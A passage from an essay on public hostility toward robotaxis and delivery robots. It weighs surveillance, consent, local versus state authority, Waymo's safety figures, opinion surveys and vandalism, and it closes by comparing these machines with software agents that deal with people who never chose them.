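A camera that records an attacker also records people walking past, and it has to be running before anyone knows there will be an attack, so nearly everyone in the footage has done nothing wrong. More recording could also add to the grievance of people who already see robotaxis as spy cars.

Waymo also monitors its passengers. In July 2026, it stopped a car in San Mateo and called the police on two teenagers who were drinking and firing gel beads from the windows, according to Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026). Two months later, San Francisco police arrested two juveniles with a loaded rifle after an alert from a Waymo, according to *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026). Few people would object to Waymo reporting a loaded rifle, but the same monitoring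 can also detect an open beer, and passengers have to trust the company to distinguish serious threats from minor offenses.

Mawakana says that Waymo refuses government requests for footage when they are "overly broad and unlawful". This commitment is useful, but it lets Waymo decide which requests fit that description. It also doesn't help passengers who want footage of what happened to them. Watson couldn't get video of an attack in which he thought he would die, although the Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run that didn't involve the Waymo.

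A better rule would let cars record the street but have them overwrite the footage after a short time unless an event such as a broken window, a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a passenger's call for help marked it for storage. A passenger could have a right to the stored clip, with uninvolved people's faces blurred. Police would need a warrant for any other footage, and the company would publish how often they asked.

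The difficult part is choosing how long to keep footage before deleting it. Police connected Burton to most of the slashings about a week after they happened, so deleting all footage after a day could have destroyed the evidence unless the cars had flagged each damaged tyre. A longer period would protect against missed flags, but operators would also be keeping a week of footage of uninvolved passers-by.

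## Whether hostility counts against deployment

Arresting a man for slashing a robotaxi's tyres doesn't settle whether the robotaxi should have been on his street. That depends on whether the deployment is legitimate, which can mean two things. It can mean that the people who live with the deployment accept it, which a survey can measure. It can also mean that the deployment meets a moral standard, such as not imposing serious burdens on people who have no say. Residents may accept an unfair service because they see no way to stop it, or reject one that prevents injuries because they believe it causes them.

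### Costs for people who never ordered a ride

Robotaxis can delay people who never ride in them. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymos that couldn't get through the dark junctions caused gridlock, according to Barmann. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks, and Waymos stopped in traffic lanes on key streets. Lynnet Spiegel, who was stuck behind six of them, told ABC7 San Francisco that the cars "should not be around" during big events (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

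Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary that state rules did not adequately cover how driverless cars behave in major incidents. He wrote that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had reportedly not worked as designed. Lurie asked the state for a framework requiring working overrides, more information for local agencies, and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. He called this "prove it before you deploy it", but seems not to have sought a full ban on the cars at major events.

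Waymo's share of the blame for the 4 July jam is disputed. In separate letters, Lurie and Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, attributed much of the jam to Waymo's cars. But San Francisco's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

In Chicago, the harm from delivery robots included broken glass and at least one injury. By the time two of the robots shattered bus shelters there in March 2026, at least 3,600 residents had signed a petition to ban them, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. A few weeks before the first crash, Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, had said he would not allow the robots into his district. Coco, whose robot caused one of the crashes, said it was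 the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. GovTech reports that a man needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. In Philadelphia, Li Gordon-Washington said a delivery robot ran over her foot as she waited at an intersection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?*.

Serve and Coco were responsible for the cost of the shelters, and Serve says it processed a claim for the man who tripped. Objectors can fairly answer that compensation is different from consent. Someone waiting for a bus is exposed to the risk of a delivery robot without getting the meal that a customer weighs against that risk.

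This argument also applies to almost everything else on the road. Nobody asked Chicago's pedestrians to approve each delivery van, and vans kill people. If everyone who bore a risk had to agree to it, there would be no traffic. A weaker but more defensible version of the objection is that a public body that answers to the affected people should have approved the machines, on terms it can change if they cause trouble.

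### Who gets to decide

Chicago comes fairly close to that standard. Two city departments run the delivery-robot pilot, and the City Council can let it lapse. Mayor Brandon Johnson said after the crashes that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs improvement. La Spata asked what residents gain from it. Both officials answer to voters in the city where the robots operate.

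San Francisco has much less control over robotaxis because California's state agencies issue the permits. Mayor Lurie therefore had to write to a state official about jams on the city's streets, and the city opposed the 2023 expansion but could not stop it. Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto car-free Market Street in 2025, as Pho (2026) notes in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. By the end of July 2026, he was standing beside Congressman Kevin Mullin, who proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up intersections. DiFeliciantonio (2026) describes the same turn to the federal government in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

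The head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said self-driving car companies must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing rules on how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

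A state has good reasons to hold some of this power. A robotaxi can cross several city boundaries in one trip, and a small city on the route could block a service that its neighbours want. Approval by an elected state government is also a form of consent. But San Franciscans make up only about 2 per cent of California's population, so other voters can outvote them on a matter that affects their streets far more than most. A sensible division would let the state judge whether a car can drive safely and let the city decide where and when it may operate during parades, fires and power cuts. California's new power to order fleets out of an emergency area partly achieves this.

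### What a ban would give up

The best argument for robotaxis is that they may prevent serious injuries. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

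Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. This matters to the argument about consent because, if the figure is right, many pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi still benefit, and a city that kept the cars out would expose them to more danger from human drivers. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* makes this case, starting with a cyclist killed by a truck six blocks from the writer's home, a death so ordinary that the writer didn't hear about it at the time.

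Waymo produced the comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the figures for human drivers match the streets and hours in which its cars operate. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by a San Francisco advocacy group that favours the cars, cites peer-reviewed research covering 56 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, a reassuringly similar result. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

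An average can also hide dangerous behaviour in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. Several had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A crash rate also leaves out the harm done when a stalled car delays an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* documents this kind of failure.

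A low crash rate per mile reduces injuries only if robotaxis replace some human driving. They also drive empty between customers and carry people who would otherwise have taken a bus. Let r be a robotaxi's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, and s the share of robotaxi miles that replace miles driven by people. Each robotaxi mile then adds r and removes s, so crashes fall when

s > r

With 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes, r is 0.18, so a fleet reduces such crashes as long as more than 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving. For serious crashes, the threshold is only 5 per cent. If the true reduction in injury-causing crashes were half what Waymo reports, the threshold would be 59 per cent, which a fleet with many empty miles might not reach. The safety argument is therefore strong if Waymo's figures are roughly right, but would be much weaker if they were badly wrong.

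There is no comparable argument for delivery robots. Coco's figure of one collision in a million miles refers to collisions with structures, and neither Coco nor Serve appears to have published a comparison between injuries from its robots and injuries from couriers in cars or on bicycles. The robots' main benefits are cheaper and more convenient deliveries, which are harder to weigh against a pedestrian needing stitches.

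Restricting the cars would also hurt riders, who take more than half a million Waymo trips a week. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away from big events might work briefly but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. His argument assumes that they have no other way to travel, which was more plausible on 4 July, when the buses were also failing.

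### Why attacks make a poor vote

Suppose a city told Waymo to leave any area where people attacked its cars often enough. In Denver, the man who eggs Waymos might reach the threshold alone. The rule would give a veto to whoever was angriest or had the most free time, and someone who threw eggs would have more influence than someone who signed a petition. It would also encourage more attacks by rewarding them.

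Attacks are also a poor measure of public opinion. In Chicago, thousands of people signed the petition, but the city's records for 2025 list only four robots that someone may have flipped or thrown into a canal. In San Francisco, support for autonomous vehicles rose from 7 points below opposition in September 2023 to 38 points above it in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Yet during that period a crowd burned a Waymo car in Chinatown, and Waymo sued two alleged vandals.

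This is a reason not to reward attacks, but it doesn't show that the attackers' complaints are wrong. In 2023 the activists who put cones on robotaxis said that the cars blocked emergency vehicles. Three years later the head of the federal safety agency made the same complaint. The merit of that complaint didn't depend on whether anyone had interfered with the cars.

Attacks, like floods, can still be a reason to suspend a service temporarily. A company can do this to protect its passengers without accepting that public hostility counts against deployment.

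### What people say about the machines

Most Americans are wary of robotaxis. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens, 31 per cent would support allowing driverless taxis in their city or town and 51 per cent would oppose it. In an August 2025 YouGov survey, 74 per cent had little or no trust in such taxis. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71 per cent would be uncomfortable riding in one. People in other countries are wary too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy.

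Some of this hostility may be softening. In March 2025, 26 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025). YouGov found 25 per cent that September and 32 per cent in May 2026. The last rise is a little larger than sampling error would easily explain, but 61 per cent were still unenthusiastic.

Part of the opposition seems to rest on a belief that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, which Waymo's crash figures strongly contradict. In the May survey, 61 per cent thought a car driven by an average person was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11 per cent chose a driverless car. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, told Nusca that people expect such cars to be "magnitudes safer" than humans, and suggested that companies could earn trust by being open about the technology's limits.

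Other objections would remain even if the safety data were perfect. In the same YouGov survey, 59 per cent named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. A University of California San Diego study found that about 85 per cent of Americans expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, though HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars. Here’s Why* (2026) notes that the survey dates from late 2021, before most people could have hailed one. Behram Wali, who worked on the study, says in UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* that people are also judging "who benefits and who bears the costs".

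San Franciscans, who see the cars every day, view them more favourably than the country as a whole does. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of registered voters, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing, 39 per cent had mixed feelings and 18 per cent reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The poll came before the 4 July jam, so opinion may have changed since. But in Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most doubted its safety.

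Surveys of delivery robots are fewer and weaker. Alice 96.5's *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025), a radio station's summary of a poll by an unnamed pollster, reports that 40 per cent thought the robots were a good thing and 35 per cent opposed them. Only one American in 11 had seen one, so most respondents were judging something they had never encountered. Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating* covers Starship's own survey of American campuses, which found 97 per cent approval. La Spata's poll of his ward found nearly the opposite.

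| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2026 | US adult citizens | 31% support driverless taxis in their town, 51% oppose |
| Mass Transit | San Francisco voters | 42% call self-driving cars a good thing, 18% negative |
| Alice 96.5 | Americans | 40% call delivery robots a good thing, 35% opposed |
| Robotics 24/7 | US campuses, in Starship's survey | 97% approve of the robots |
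| 404 Media | People who answered La Spata's poll | 83% strongly disagreed with allowing delivery robots |

Neither the campus result nor the alderman's poll is a good estimate for an ordinary city. Students on a campus order from the robots and have wide paths to share with them. People who answer an alderman's poll probably include many who are already annoyed.

Few surveys focus on people who share the road with self-driving cars without riding in them. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed a 2021 survey of Pittsburgh pedestrians and cyclists. The 787 respondents in a breakdown by car ownership gave the cars an average safety rating of about 3.7 out of 5, which is mildly favourable. But the cars they had encountered were mostly test vehicles with a person at the wheel, and a minority of respondents may have been frightened despite the favourable average.

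### Disliking a robot and approving of damage

No published survey appears to ask whether it is acceptable to vandalise a robotaxi or delivery robot. YouGov hasn't reported the results of 59 other questions in its May survey, and the questions it has published don't mention vandalism. The 51 per cent who oppose driverless taxis in their town therefore can't be assumed to sympathise with people who burn them. Many presumably want the council to refuse a permit and would be appalled by arson.

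Writers sometimes treat the two attitudes as one. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) attributes a rise in vandalism of Waymos to fragile public trust and "AI anxiety". Anxiety may well contribute, but if low trust were the main cause, attacks on the cars in San Francisco should have fallen as support grew, and nobody has shown that they did.

The closest poll concerns Teslas. In March 2025, when people were burning the cars in protest at Elon Musk's role in the Trump administration, O'Neil (2025) reported in *Tesla Owners Not Connected to DOGE or Musk Are Acceptable Victims* that a surprising number of Americans approved of the violence, with the headline giving a figure of 31 per cent among Democrats. The article appeared in a conservative outlet, and "acceptable victims" is a loaded way to describe a survey answer. The comparison with robotaxis is also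 limited, because Teslas have owners at the wheel and the anger was at Musk. Still, the poll suggests that approval of damage can be fairly common when people see a car as a political symbol, which is a reason to ask the same question about robotaxis.

Research on robots gives a different impression. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* asked viewers of its abuse videos whether the treatment was morally acceptable and whether robots should have legal protection. Viewers in Bartneck and Keijsers's study disapproved, on average, of the abuse they watched. But these viewers were judging cruelty to a robot that had done nothing to them, which is quite unlike judging damage to a company whose cars had blocked their bus.

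A useful survey would ask the same people whether they want the machines removed, whether they approve of blocking one without damaging it, and whether they approve of breaking one. It would also ask about ordinary taxis and rental scooters for comparison, because some people who excuse smashing a robotaxi would excuse smashing any company's property.

### Asking, paying and exempting residents

Three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, according to a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, a transport research group at the University of Texas. This is a good democratic argument for consulting communities, but no study appears to have tested whether consultation also reduces attacks. It might calm people who felt ignored, but it would do little to stop drunk people or children showing off to friends.

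Residents who are consulted may also say no. A company that asked them and went ahead anyway might provoke more anger than one that had never asked. La Spata at least acted on his poll's result. Futurism reports that when San Francisco held a hearing on an incident that had stopped hundreds of Waymos, labour activists and rideshare drivers came to air their wider complaints about the cars. The hearing gave them a lawful outlet, but nothing indicates whether any would-be attackers were among them.

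Paying residents looks expensive. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked Americans who opposed a local data centre, or had no opinion, what payment would win their support. The median was $10,000, and 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. These are hypothetical answers about a large industrial building, and people would probably ask less for a small robot that passes twice a day. But even $1,000 for each of 1,000 neighbours would cost $1 million, about the price of 100 of Philadelphia's delivery robots. A company might do better to fund something residents can see, such as kerb repairs that help both wheelchair users and robots. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would reduce attacks either.

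Zones without robots are the surest way to respect an area's refusal, and they end attacks there because there are no robots to attack. It is harder to establish whether they reduce attacks elsewhere. A study in Chicago could test this, because some wards might accept the robots and others refuse them, but recorded incidents are rare. Going by the city's 2025 records, about one robot was flipped or dumped per 7,500 miles. To have a good chance of detecting that consultation had halved this rate, a study would need roughly 46 incidents in wards without consultation and 23 in wards with it, or about 345,000 miles in each group. At 2025's mileage, that would take 23 years. Counting shoves and deliberate blocking, which are far more common, could shorten the study to months, but only if the companies shared those records.

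The evidence for familiarity is better, though it concerns comfort rather than hostility. Pew Research Center found that 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. Much of that gap could exist because nervous people avoid riding in driverless cars. A survey reported by InsideEVs partly avoids this problem by comparing places. Among women in areas that Waymo serves, 56 per cent were more concerned about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69 per cent of women elsewhere.

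More use doesn't always bring more goodwill. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans became more willing to consider Waymo in 2026 while their impression of it worsened. People may come to rely on a company they increasingly dislike, as many do with airlines.

### Software agents among people who did not choose them

A software agent can also burden people who never agreed to deal with it. Someone who sends an agent to book a table saves a few minutes, but the restaurant's staff have to answer it. If thousands of people do the same, the staff have extra work for which no customer feels responsible. Objecting to this is as reasonable as objecting to a pavement filling with delivery robots, because in both cases the people who benefit aren't the ones who put up with the nuisance.

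The argument against rewarding sabotage also applies to software agents. A restaurant owner who gives a booking agent false information may ruin the evening of a customer who did nothing wrong. The owner could make the objection clear by refusing to deal with agents, without harming anyone by deception.

Refusing to deal with an autonomous agent is much easier with software than on a street. A shop can decline to serve software agents and a person can hang up on one, but a pedestrian can't avoid sharing the pavement with robots. Requiring individual consent is therefore unworkable for traffic but realistic for many software agents, provided they identify themselves and the other party can reach a human instead. This standard fails where people have no real choice, for example when the only way to dispute a bill is through the company's agent.

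Agents also have no body that could block an ambulance or run over a foot, and being out of sight may spare them some hostility. Most Americans would be comfortable with robots in a shop's stock room, but only 39 per cent with robots at self-checkout, according to Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs, survey shows*. But being out of sight also makes it harder for the public to notice and report problems with agents. A resident can photograph a stalled Waymo and send the picture to the mayor, while someone outbid by an agent for a concert ticket may never know that it was there.

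*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) found that people rated AI applications as more acceptable when more of the public had experience with them. This fits the robotaxi surveys and has the same weakness, since people may use what they already find acceptable. Participants also strongly disapproved of an organisation pushing an AI system beyond its safety limits and possibly damaging it (1.61 on a seven-point scale), but widely accepted deleting a personal AI that asked not to be "killed". So with software too, people can be willing to see a system switched off without approving of damaging it.

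The comparison between software agents and machines on the street is weakest on consultation. The alderman of Chicago's 1st Ward can poll its residents, but the people a booking agent contacts may live in a dozen cities and have no representative in common. Rules for such agents would therefore have to come from national law, or from the websites and telephone networks they use to reach people.
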